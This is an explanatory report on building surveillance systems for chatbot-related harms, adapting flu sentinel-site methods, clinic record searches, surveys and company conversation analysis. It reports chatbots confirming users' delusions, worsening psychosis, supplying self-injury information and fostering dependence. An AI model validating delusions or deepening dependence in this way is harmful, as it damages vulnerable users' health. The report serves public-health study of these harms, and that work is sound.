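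She was also badly short of sleep and taking a prescription stimulant, both of which can contribute to psychosis. The hospital discharged her with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and had yet to rule out bipolar disorder. Three months later she relapsed, after she stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant, went back to the chatbot and lost sleep while traveling. Pierre and colleagues called the case "AI-associated psychosis" in their title. Someone counting published cases would include her, but would miss her if they relied on the hospital diagnosis, which didn't mention AI.

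The label "AI Psychosis" suggests a cause, which a case definition should leave open. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, mention it among current concerns and argue that mental illness arises from many genetic and environmental factors acting together.

Officials can write criteria before they agree about causes. Fitzner and colleagues point out that health authorities revised their definitions of HIV infection and AIDS several times between 1982 and 2014, as they learned about the syndrome and then isolated the virus. For the open reporting service, the planners could provisionally count any patient if a clinician finds a new or clearly worse delusion and the patient discussed its subject with a chatbot in the previous month. The clinician would record sleep loss, drugs and earlier illness on the same form. Both of the woman's episodes would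 count, and analysts could later exclude patients who took stimulants or had lost sleep and count the rest.

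## Choosing how many sites and where to put them

WHO's 2013 flu surveillance standards put feasibility and representativeness ahead of every other criterion for choosing sites. They set no ideal number of sites. WHO advised countries to start with one or a few and expand only if those worked well, reasoning that a small amount of good data is generally more useful than a large amount of poor data.

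A site is feasible if its staff want to take part, can report reliably and have stable funding. It is representative if its patients resemble the population the network is meant to describe. General clinics are usually more representative than specialist ones, since the patients at a diabetes clinic, for example, would differ from the wider group of people who catch flu. WHO also wanted planners to consider the mix of urban and rural areas, age groups, incomes and climates.

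To estimate total burden, planners must also know how many people each site serves. *A toolkit for planning and implementing acute febrile illness (AFI) surveillance* (Kazazian, Silver and colleagues, 2024) adds that planners need to know who seeks care and who stays at home. It suggests that community surveillance may work better than sentinel sites for drawing conclusions about a whole population.

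### From 2,165 hospitals to six

*Application of WHO's guideline for the selection of sentinel sites* (Susilarini, Sitorus and colleagues, 2014) describes how Indonesia applied WHO's criteria when it set up a network to monitor severe respiratory illness in 2013. The country had 2,165 hospitals, far too many to inspect, so officials considered only the 50 public hospitals that had taken part in earlier surveillance systems. They removed those with poor records of complete and timely reporting, sorted the remaining 20 by region, and picked eight to visit.

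Teams spent four to six hours at each hospital with a 21-question checklist that ranged from refrigerators to patients' incomes. Managers at two hospitals were unwilling to take part, so the officials dropped both. That left six, the number they could afford. Each site cost about $40,000 a year. Supervision visits and national meetings took up nearly half of that, more than twice the cost of handling and testing specimens.

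This was a sensible way to find reliable hospitals, but it favoured places that the government already monitored, because a hospital that had never taken part in surveillance could not get onto the list. The regions were also unevenly represented. Susilarini and colleagues say that officials kept the best two hospitals in each region, yet four of the eight they visited were in the central region, and the north and west had one each.

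The officials resisted pressure to put a site in every province. They argued that neighbouring provinces with similar populations would supply more patients but little new information. Mathematical methods for placing sites rely on the same idea.

### Adding one site at a time

In the maximal coverage model, planners choose a distance, such as a 30-minute drive, and look for the set of sites that puts the most people within that distance of at least one site. In the K-median model, they choose K sites so as to minimise this total:

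sum over all people of (distance to the nearest chosen site)

The two models treat remote people differently. Under maximal coverage, someone who lives an hour from a site and someone who lives five hours away both count as uncovered. The second person adds more to the K-median total, so planners who use K-median may move a site towards a remote area.

Checking every possible set of sites is impractical because there are more than three billion trillion ways to choose 19 sites from 117 candidates. Planners therefore often use a greedy method, in which they pick the best single site, then the site that adds the most to it, and so on.

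Suppose a population has five groups, containing 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the people, and there are three possible sites.

| Site | Groups covered | Coverage alone | Added after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First and second | 55% | – |
| B | Second and third | 45% | 20 points |
| C | Third and fourth | 35% | 35 points |

The planners pick A first. B is larger than C, but A already covers the second group, so B would add only the third group, which is 20% of people. C doesn't overlap with A, so it adds its full 35%. A and C together cover 90% of people, and B would then add nobody.

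The greedy method doesn't always find the best answer. Suppose there were also a site D that covered the first, third and fifth groups, or 60%. The planners would pick D first and could then reach only 85% with a second site, while A and C together would cover 90%. Still, for the maximal coverage problem, the greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee depends on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity, meaning that the coverage a site would add never increases as the network grows.

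Returns diminish quickly in practice. *Optimizing influenza sentinel surveillance at the state level* (Polgreen et al., 2009) used the method to place flu sites in Iowa, counting people as covered if they lived within 20 miles of one. The first site covered 15% of the state's population, and the second raised that to 25%. Ten sites covered 56%, as many people as the state's 22 existing sites did.

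### What better placement achieves

Living near a site doesn't mean that the site will record your illness. In *How many suffice?*, Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues (2013) therefore tested Iowa networks on two million billing records, covering eight flu seasons, from Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes. For each case, they simulated which site the patient would visit, based on driving distance and how many patients each site usually attracted.

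Iowa's 19 volunteer sites detected 24.2% of the cases. Nineteen sites chosen by maximal coverage detected 28.5%, and 17 chosen this way were enough to match the volunteer sites. Random sets of 19 averaged only 13.7%. The K-median sites detected 22.2%, but for cases with a specific flu diagnosis, 12 K-median sites matched the existing 19.

Tracking the timing of cases took far fewer sites. Two well-placed sites produced a curve that correlated at 0.9 with the true rise and fall of cases. Fairchild and colleagues say in their summary that a network could match the existing one on timing with 59% fewer sites. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the number needed as both six and 11, which would be 68% or 42% fewer, but any of these figures is lower than the number needed to count cases.

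That is encouraging for the planners, who mainly want to follow the trend in dependence, but Iowa needs few sites because flu rises and falls across the state at much the same time. Nobody knows whether chatbot dependence rises among teenagers and pensioners at the same time. If it doesn't, two sites could easily miss the change.

Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers (2012), in *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*, chose clinics for how well they predicted flu hospitalizations across Texas, rather than for coverage. They started with one hypothetical clinic in each ZIP code and repeatedly added to the network whichever one most improved the prediction. The hypothetical clinics sometimes failed to report, as real ones do. They note that of the 205 providers in the Texas network in 2009–10, only about half reported in most weeks.

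Only two of the first ten clinics chosen were in major population centres. Flu levels in the big Texas cities rise and fall together, so a clinic in San Antonio also shows roughly what is happening in Austin and Dallas. State officials had concentrated on cities because CDC advises one provider per 250,000 residents, and much of the resulting data was redundant.

The researchers then chose clinics using data from 2001 to 2007 and tried to predict hospitalizations in 2008. Their networks predicted better than those based on coverage or population density, up to about 100 clinics. Beyond that, there were too many clinics for the 222 weeks of past data, and the model began to fit noise. The researchers also warn that a network tuned to seasonal flu may do badly in a pandemic.

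Another test included Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from internet searches, as one more provider. It was chosen first, and the best clinics to add were in less urban places than those chosen without it. Planners who obtain usage data from an AI company could likewise treat those data as one site and choose the others to reach people the data miss.

Flu can be estimated even in places with no surveillance site. *Optimizing respiratory virus surveillance networks using uncertainty propagation* (Pei, Teng and colleagues, 2021) modelled how commuters carry flu between 35 US states and used each week's data from some states to correct the estimates for others. Over nine seasons, leaving out one state's data did not seriously worsen the forecasts for that state.

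Choosing which states to monitor by how well their data would limit the growth of uncertainty in the model usually gave better short-term forecasts than monitoring the states with the most people or commuters. A much simpler method worked nearly as well. It ranks places by the ratio of their population to the average population of their neighbours and monitors the highest-ranked first. Washington is third among the 35 states on this ratio, though only 11th in population. In simulated outbreaks across 3,108 counties, monitoring more than a tenth of the counties brought little further improvement.

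For AI harms, planners have no equivalent of the commuting data. Research on honeybees shows how much such knowledge matters. Inspectors in England and Wales regularly check 131 apiaries (sites where beekeepers keep hives) for foreign pests. *Efficient use of sentinel sites* (Keeling, Datta and colleagues, 2017) simulated invasions among more than 50,000 apiaries. The existing 131, which are spread fairly evenly to share out the inspectors' work, did no better than 131 chosen at random. Choosing 131 based on likely entry points, such as bee importers and ports, worked as well as choosing about 500 at random. However, the simulated pests also arrived near those entry points, so much of the advantage could vanish if inspectors are wrong about where pests arrive.

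Efficient placement can also leave people out. Brazil's flu network covers 199 municipalities but has no site in nine of the country's 34 Indigenous health districts, which are home to 1.11 million people. Oliveira, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Human Mobility and Health Care Coverage in Sentinel Surveillance*, searched for the 199 municipalities that would cover the most likely disease routes while including at least one in every district. Brazil would have to replace 108 of its current municipalities, and coverage of the routes would rise from 52.4% to 69.2%, less than one percentage point below the 70% possible without the district requirement.

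This is a calculation that Brazil has not yet tried in practice. The word "covered" also overstates the reach of surveillance in some of these districts. The nine districts without a site average about 83,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Austria, and patients in one town may reveal little about remote villages.

### Friends as early sensors

Planners can choose people instead of places. People with many contacts tend to catch flu early, so monitoring them could give advance warning. Mapping everybody's contacts is expensive, but planners can instead pick people at random, ask them to name their friends, and monitor those friends. Popular people get named more often, so the friends have more friends, on average, than the people who named them.

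If people have μ friends on average, with variance σ², the average friend has μ + σ²/μ friends. Suppose half of a school's students have 5 friends and half have 15. The mean is 10 and the variance is 25, so the average friend has 10 + 25/10 = 12.5 friends. If every student had exactly 10 friends, asking students to name friends would not find better-connected students.

Christakis and Fowler tried this at Harvard during the 2009 flu pandemic, with 319 random students and 425 of their friends (*Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, 2010). The outbreak ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends based on diagnoses by medical staff, but only 3.2 days earlier based on the students' own reports of symptoms. The smaller figure may be the better guide for AI harms, because a network would measure them mostly by asking people.

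Ideas can spread in a similar way. *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks* (Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues, 2014) compared random Twitter users with accounts those users followed. The followed accounts used 32 widespread hashtags an average of 7.1 days earlier. In a separate test of 24 new hashtags, the lead ranged from zero to 20 days.

Part of this lead arose because the followed accounts sent 154 tweets each over six months, while the random users sent 55, and people who post more tend to use any hashtag sooner. To separate this effect from real spread, the researchers shuffled the times of the posts and measured the lead again. About 65% of the new hashtags had a lead that heavier posting couldn't explain. The method also assumes that what it tracks spreads from person to person. If everyone hears of it from the same broadcast, being well connected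 gives no head start.

Monitoring the best-connected people gives even earlier warning, but it distorts estimates of how common a problem is. In *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks*, Herrera, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) simulated outbreaks among users of public Wi-Fi in Montreal. When each early case infected three others, monitoring the best-connected 1% gave 35 days' warning, but the peak level of infection among them was 29 times that of the whole network. Monitoring friends of randomly chosen users gave a shorter but more consistent warning. Among engineering students in Venezuela, who all had similar numbers of contacts, monitoring friends gave almost no early warning.

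The best sites also depend on the network's structure. *Efficient sentinel surveillance strategies for preventing epidemics on networks* (2020) recommends placing sentinels at hubs when the number of contacts varies greatly between nodes, and spreading them across regions when the network divides into separate clusters.

For AI harms, friends would be most useful as sensors for false claims, because people pass these on to each other. They would be less useful for detecting dependence, because it isn't clear that dependence spreads between friends, and a quarterly survey would miss a two-week lead.

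### Distance without a map

When placing sites to detect AI harms, planners could replace geographic distance with differences in age, language, product, purpose of use and vulnerability. Two teenagers on the same street may use AI in completely different ways, and people at opposite ends of a country may use the same companion app. Nobody appears to have tested such a measure for this purpose, so planners would have to start with guesses.

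A simple distance measure adds points for each difference between two users. Planners might give 1 point each for a different age band, language or product, and 2 each for a different purpose or level of vulnerability. Suppose a site recruits healthy teenagers who use a general chatbot for homework. A similar teenager who uses it in another language is at distance 1. A lonely widower who talks to a companion app for comfort is at distance 6, because he differs in everything except language. If the planners count distances up to 1 as covered, the site covers the other teenager but not the widower.

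Five age bands, four languages, six products, five purposes and two levels of vulnerability combine to make 1,200 kinds of user. No network could have a site for each, but the planners could estimate how many users each possible site would cover, then add sites one at a time, each time choosing the one that covers the most users not already covered.

Ideally, the planners would learn the points from data, as in Texas, and treat two groups as close if their rates of dependence rise and fall together. But the Texas study used 222 weeks of data, and a quarterly survey would need more than 55 years to collect as many observations. More realistically, they could survey every major group once at the start and treat groups with similar rates as close. They would need to repeat the survey every year or two because, unlike the locations of towns, people's use of AI changes. Somebody who uses a chatbot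 only for work in January may also have a companion app by June.

Sites that cover the most users can also miss most of the harm. Suppose the five groups in the earlier example are types of chatbot user, and the smallest, with 10% of users, is isolated people who rely on companion apps. If 5.5% of this group and 0.5% of everyone else are dependent, the overall rate is 1%. Sites A and C cover 90% of users but only 45% of the dependent ones, so the rate estimated from their data would be 0.5%, half the true figure. Replacing C with a site for the smallest group would reduce coverage to 65% of users but raise it to 82.5% of the dependent ones.

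Flu surveillance has this kind of gap. *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance* (Scarpino, Scott and colleagues, 2020) found that US data represent richer groups much better than poorer ones and perform poorly for the communities most at risk.

### Choosing high-risk groups and early adopters

Planners don't know in advance which users are most at risk, just as bee inspectors can't be sure where a pest will land, so Brazil's rule is a reasonable safeguard. Planners could require at least one site for each group that experts have good reason to worry about, such as teenagers who use companion apps or psychiatric patients, and then choose the other sites greedily.

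Network designers should define the groups they recruit by age, health or type of use, not by signs of dependence. If they recruited people for their high scores on a dependence questionnaire, the average score would probably fall in the next round even if nothing had changed, because some of those people would have first answered it during an unusually bad month.

Deliberately including many high-risk users makes the raw total too high. In the example, if half of the people interviewed came from the companion-app group, the raw rate would be 3%, three times the truth. The planners can correct this by weighting each group by its real share of users:

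0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%

The correction works only if they know those shares, and companies hold most of the information.

Early adopters might reveal a harm before it becomes common. To find them, the planners could ask randomly chosen users to name an acquaintance who tries new AI products before they do, and invite that acquaintance to join. Early adopters would probably be heavier users than average, like the well-connected accounts on Twitter, so their rate of harm could be higher than that of users overall. It could also be lower, if they understand the products better and spot false answers more quickly. And if a harm mostly affects lonely people who take up chatbots late, a lack of harm among early adopters would be falsely reassuring.

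Planners should survey early adopters alongside a random group, but use the early adopters' responses only for warnings, not to estimate how common a harm is. Early adopters may give no advance warning when a company releases a new model to everyone on the same day.

### How many sites to start with

People at the same site tend to resemble one another, so 200 students from one school give less information than 200 students from 200 schools. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

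design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people surveyed at each site, and ρ is the share of the variation between people that comes from differences between sites. Suppose the planners survey 2,000 users and ρ is 0.01. With 10 sites of 200 people, the design effect is 2.99, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 670 people. With 40 sites of 50, it is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,340.

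Many small sites are therefore better than a few large ones, as long as the planners can supervise them. Planners might begin with ten, including one for each high-risk group, to find out whether staff can apply the case definitions and report on time. But an effective sample of 670 people would contain only about seven dependent users if the true rate were 1%, too few to follow a trend. Planners should treat the first year as a trial and add sites before publishing any claim that dependence is rising or falling.

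## Using clinics, schools, helplines and survey panels as sites

The ten sites in the planners' trial year could be psychiatric clinics, schools, helplines or survey panels, and each type would reach different people. A psychiatric clinic sees people who are already ill and have sought help, or whom someone else has brought in. A survey panel, a group of people who agree to answer questions repeatedly, also reaches people who would never go to a clinic. Most people who are dependent on a chatbot would probably never go to one.

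### Searching psychiatric records in Denmark

The easiest way to use clinics as sites is to search the notes staff already keep on patients. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2025) did this with records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. The records contained more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025.

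Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes how researchers searched patient notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings such as "ChatGBT", which they got by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes separately, then discussed any they disagreed about.

The researchers judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of them. Six had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked a chatbot about methods of self-injury, and five with eating disorders had used chatbots to fixate on calories. Thirty-two patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and another 20 used them for practical tasks.

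The share of patients identified (38 of 54,000, or 0.07%) does not measure the prevalence of chatbot harm among psychiatric patients, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The 38 are patients who happened to mention one to a clinician who then wrote it down. The search terms would also miss many notes that named only some other product. The 54,000 include people who never used a chatbot.

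Dividing 38 by 126 gives 30%, which is no better because harmful use is probably overrepresented among the 126. Clinicians are more likely to write about a chatbot that encouraged a patient's delusions than about one that helped with a shopping list.

The count can't show a trend either. Notes about potentially harmful use became clearly more common over the period, but in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology. Suppose chatbots harm 100 patients at a hospital every year. If staff record 10 of these cases in the first year and 30 in the third, the count triples while the harm stays the same. Staff would still miss 70 cases in the third year, which is consistent with Østergaard's description of the 38 cases as "the tip of the iceberg".

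*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, the search identified 28 whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. That is 0.013%, compared with 0.02% for the 11 Danish patients whose delusions worsened. The rates are fairly close, perhaps only because clinicians in both places seldom wrote about chatbots.

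Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it's hard to see why the two should agree. OpenAI's figure is five times higher, covers a single week, and includes people whose symptoms have nothing to do with chatbots.

In the Vanderbilt study, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients whose chatbot use was neutral. Clinics for early psychosis might therefore see more of these cases than other psychiatric clinics, which would make them good sites. However, clinicians may also take a fuller history from a new patient and so hear more about chatbots.

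Morrin's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* proposes another search of psychiatric records, including a closer review of patients with psychosis. The search will have the same weakness if staff there don't routinely ask about chatbots.

### What a standard question changes

Between October 2025 and March 2026, a psychotherapy clinic at a university hospital in Essen, Germany, gave new patients a questionnaire that included the question "have you used an AI chatbot to consult it about mental health?", with ChatGPT as an example. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that 245 of the 812 who answered, or 30.1%, said yes. Danish staff had mentioned chatbots in the notes of about 0.2% of patients. The patients and the years differ, but much of that gap must come from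 asking patients directly instead of relying on staff notes.

By asking patients a standard question, a clinic records the "no" answers too, which gives it a denominator for calculating rates. It can also count the patients who didn't answer. Another 236 patients in Essen skipped the question, so the true figure could range from 23%, if none of them had used a chatbot this way, to 46%, if all of them had. Diel and colleagues estimated from age, sex and diagnosis that about 29.5% of them had, which would leave the result almost unchanged.

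For surveillance, planners should replace "Have you ever" questions with questions about the past three months, which could show a fall in use as well as a rise. "Have you ever" questions are poor at showing a decline because someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 will always truthfully answer yes.

They would also have to ask about harm separately from helpfulness, because an unhelpful answer may do no damage and a patient may be pleased with a chatbot that is making things worse. In Essen, 121 of 197 users said they had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of the 121 found it unhelpful, but these figures don't show how many were harmed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests that clinicians ask which models patients use, why, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. *The AWARE Framework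 for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* adds questions about the patient's attachment to the chatbot and hold on reality. The planners could start with the two signs of dependence in their draft definition, failed attempts to cut back and harm to daily life, and keep the wording fixed.

Clinics will miss some of what patients tell chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

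A change in who comes to the clinic could also look like a change in behaviour. In Essen, 46% of patients under 30 had consulted a chatbot about mental health, compared with 10% of those aged 60 or over. If the clinic attracted more young patients, its overall figure would rise even with no change in behaviour at any age. Planners should therefore compare patients of the same age from one quarter to the next. An electronic questionnaire could supply these figures every week, whereas the Danish and Vanderbilt researchers had to look back over about three years of notes.

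### A monthly card for rare cases

When a doctor sends no reports to the planners' open reporting service, the planners can't tell whether the doctor has seen no cases or has forgotten to report them. Reporting schemes for rare childhood diseases deal with this by asking doctors to reply even when they have nothing to report.

The British Paediatric Surveillance Unit emails specialists a list of conditions around the first of each month, according to its *Data platform*. Each doctor reports any cases seen in the previous month or clicks "Nothing to report". Doctors who don't respond get a weekly reminder, and those who report a case fill in a questionnaire about it. The unit expects a given doctor to see none of the conditions in most months.

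The unit can see when reporting weakens because it knows who has replied. Its *BPSU Five-Year Report 2021-2025* (2026) states that the response rate fell to about 67% in 2023, as doctors got used to a new website, and averaged 79% in 2024. If 79% of doctors report instead of 67%, the number of reported cases could rise by 18% without any change in the disease. Some of the recovery in the response rate may have come from the unit removing retired doctors from its list in 2024, which raises the rate even if nobody sends in an extra report.

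Doctors who reply can still miss cases. *Case ascertainment in active paediatric surveillance systems* (2019) reviewed the British unit's studies and found that they caught 49% to 94% of cases, depending on the study. These are upper estimates.

The method would suit the rarest harm in the invented country, the 40 psychotic episodes a year to which chatbots contribute. At the British rates, a monthly card for psychiatrists would catch 20 to 38 of them, while open reporting might catch four. The card would probably catch fewer than the British rates suggest, because a psychiatrist who never asks about chatbots will click "nothing to report" in good faith, whereas a paralysed child is hard to overlook. Psychiatrists who receive the card therefore also need to ask patients the standard question about chatbots.

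Canada runs a similar scheme with about 2,700 doctors, of whom about 80% respond each month. The Canadian Paediatric Surveillance Program's *2025 Results* (2026) advises researchers to choose conditions with fewer than 500 cases a year, which rules out dependence on AI. Doctors report suspected cases too, and the researchers later remove duplicates and cases that don't meet the definition. The scheme misses children who see only a family doctor.

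None of the British unit's listed studies for 2021–25 or the Canadian scheme's studies for 2025 are about AI. But both schemes accept harms other than disease. The British unit has studied swallowed button batteries, and the Canadian scheme has asked about vaping injuries and harm from medical appointments held by phone or video.

A British scheme called CAPSS may be the best existing place for a question about chatbots. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *CAPSS application process* explains that the scheme sends the same kind of monthly card to child and adolescent psychiatrists and invites proposals for new studies. Researchers have also sent questionnaires through both British schemes at once, for a study of an eating disorder that both paediatricians and psychiatrists treat.

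Polls of clinicians are quicker but provide much weaker evidence. The British Psychological Society polled 197 practitioners in 2026, and they reported a 49% rise over 12 months in patients using AI for support (Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). That figure rests on memory unless the practitioners had been keeping count. The Canadian Medical Association surveyed 645 physicians in April 2026, partly about patients who followed false health information, but the question combined AI with all other online sources (CP24, 2026, *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds*).

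Collecting anecdotes can also lead to double counting. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about patients who used chatbots. One of these patients is almost certainly the woman in Pierre and colleagues' case report who believed she could talk to her dead brother, so anyone who added up published cases would probably count her twice.

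### Emergency departments, poison centres, helplines and schools

Other services see people whom psychiatrists don't, and some could report within a day. It is unclear whether any emergency department, poison centre or helpline routinely records chatbot use. The table shows what each could offer if it did.

| Site | Whom it would see | Whom it would miss | Possible speed | What could distort it |
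|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | People in a sudden crisis | People who decline slowly | About a day | Staff ask more often after a news story |
| Poison centre | Callers worried about something they took, including some who never go to hospital | People who don't suspect poisoning | About a day | Publicity prompts more calls |
| Helpline | People in distress who want to talk to a person | People who talk to a chatbot instead | About a day | Callers switch to chatbots, or call repeatedly |
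| School survey | Most children of a given age | Absent and home-educated children | Once a term | Pupils fear that teachers will read their answers |

Emergency departments have the best existing surveillance system, since most in the United States already send visit data to a national one. CDC's *Advancing Syndromic Surveillance Through Connection* describes a February 2026 symposium where health officials discussed using these data to monitor substance use, violence, injury and environmental hazards. AI was not among the main themes.

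The planners could search emergency notes for "chatbot", as the Danish researchers did, but a nurse hurriedly recording an overdose has little reason to mention a chatbot. A tick box for "patient followed advice from an AI system" would work better. Sentinel surveys are too small to catch poisonings that follow bad medical advice, so poison centres could use the same box to help detect them.

Helpline data would be easy to misread. If lonely people start talking to chatbots instead of calling, calls will fall and it will look as if fewer people are lonely. The share of callers who mention a chatbot could fall too, if the heaviest users are the first to stop calling. Counsellors can't interrupt somebody in crisis to go through a questionnaire. After the call, they could record any mention of a chatbot, and planners could use these records as leads to investigate, but not to estimate rates.

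Schools reach children who haven't asked for help. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), which draws on a report by the broadcaster NPR, more than half already used chatbots. About two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with a human peer.

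That preference might be an early sign of dependence, or it might just reflect an unpleasant class. Asking again every term would show whether it was becoming more common. Prinstein also said that children used chatbots for reasons they wouldn't share with parents and teachers. Teachers' impressions will therefore miss much of this use, so a school should let pupils answer privately and send the answers straight to the researchers.

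### Panels for people who never seek help

The planners mainly want to know about all adults who use a chatbot weekly, and few of those adults will go to any of these services because of their chatbot use. A representative panel is the most direct way to reach them. It also includes people who don't use AI, whom company data leave out. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* compares relying on company data to studying smoking only among people who buy cigarettes.

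That paper uses a 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults from AmeriSpeak, a panel run by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. The survey found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Use for health followed a different pattern, at 17% overall, 30% among Black adults and 9% among Hispanic adults. A site that recruited mainly college graduates could therefore misjudge who gets health advice from AI. The figures for racial groups come from small samples and may be quite inaccurate.

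Surveys of young people also need to ask what they use AI for. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of US teenagers had used chatbots. Far fewer seem to use them for comfort. OCMH (2026), a newsletter on youth mental health research, summarises a national survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, in which 13% overall and 22% of those aged 18 to 21 had used generative AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous. Almost all of these users (93%) rated it somewhat or very helpful, so a network that asked only about satisfaction would find hardly any harm.

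These surveys describe use, and *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* states that no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes, at least in the United States. A Canadian survey comes closer because it asked people directly about harm. The polling firm Abacus Data surveyed 5,001 Canadians for the Canadian Medical Association in early November 2025. CADE's *Canadian doctors warn of health risks linked to AI-generated medical advice* reports that many of them described misinformation and bad effects on their health.

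People's answers about whether AI has harmed them depend on their recognising the harm and blaming the right source. Someone who still believes a chatbot's false claim won't report it, and someone whose condition was going to get worse anyway may blame the chatbot. Planners could avoid part of this problem by asking separately about chatbot use, sleep, friendships and beliefs, and leaving analysts to look for connections between them.

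For each quarterly round, the planners would have to either question the same people again or draw a new sample. Measuring misinformation uptake requires the same people, because a case is someone whose answer changes. But people leave panels, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 1,000 weekly users join, including 10 who are dependent. If half of the dependent users and a fifth of the others drop out, 5 of the remaining 797 are dependent, so measured prevalence falls from 1% to 0.6% although nobody has recovered. Repeated questions about chatbot use may also make people notice their own use, and some may cut back. Replacing a quarter of the panel each round would limit both problems, and comparing the newcomers' answers with everyone else's would show how serious they were.

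A panel will still miss many of the worst-affected people, since someone in a psychiatric ward is unlikely to answer surveys. The planners could therefore ask the panel and new patients at their clinics the same few questions. If reported dependence rose at the clinics but stayed level in the panel, the planners should first check whether the clinics had begun to see a different mix of patients.

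## Using company records, donated data and test accounts as sites

Clinics and panels depend on what people remember and are willing to say. AI companies hold the actual conversations, so planners could treat a company's records as another site. Planners could also ask volunteers to share their chat histories, or open test accounts and record how chatbots respond.

### How Clio works

People tell chatbots private things, and no company could have its staff read millions of conversations anyway. Anthropic's answer is Clio, a tool in which AI models read the conversations and analysts see only summaries. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

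1. Clio extracts features of each conversation, such as its language, its length and a short description of its topic. The model that writes the description has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. It drops any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a summary.
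5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

For example, if a woman asks how to apologise to her sister, the description might be "advice on a family quarrel". An analyst would see only how many conversations were grouped with hers and what they had in common.

To test Clio, the researchers gave it 19,476 invented conversations on known topics. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a million real conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at over 10%. Japanese speakers were unusually likely to discuss elder care.

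Dropping small groups protects privacy but hides rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. In a sample of 100,000, a harm that occurs in fewer than 1 in 2,000 conversations would fall below that minimum. A harm that occurs in 80 conversations would also be missed if Clio split them into two groups of 40. When Anthropic investigates abuse of its own systems, it turns off the minimum and can trace results to individual accounts, but only a few authorised staff see those results.

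Clio also doesn't support analysis by geography, so a health ministry couldn't currently use it to get a figure for its own country.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

If researchers already know which harm they want to count, a model can rate each conversation against written criteria. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this for 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

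A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A severe risk of false belief, such as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

The model also rated dependence. One summary describes people who asked whether they should shower or eat first, and who kept coming back after saying they would act independently. That is close to the loss of control in the planners' draft definition. But the researchers rated each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether 50 such conversations came from 50 people or from one. They also couldn't check whether anyone's work or friendships had suffered, unless the person mentioned it.

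The ratings are rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but a model that rates a moderate case as severe also meets that standard. As with the planners' questionnaire, even a low false positive rate could produce more false cases than real ones. If the model wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad picture, not as precise estimates.

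The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If personal conversations became a larger share of the total, the overall rate would rise even if no topic became riskier, so the planners should ask for a separate rate for each topic.

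Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't explain the whole increase.

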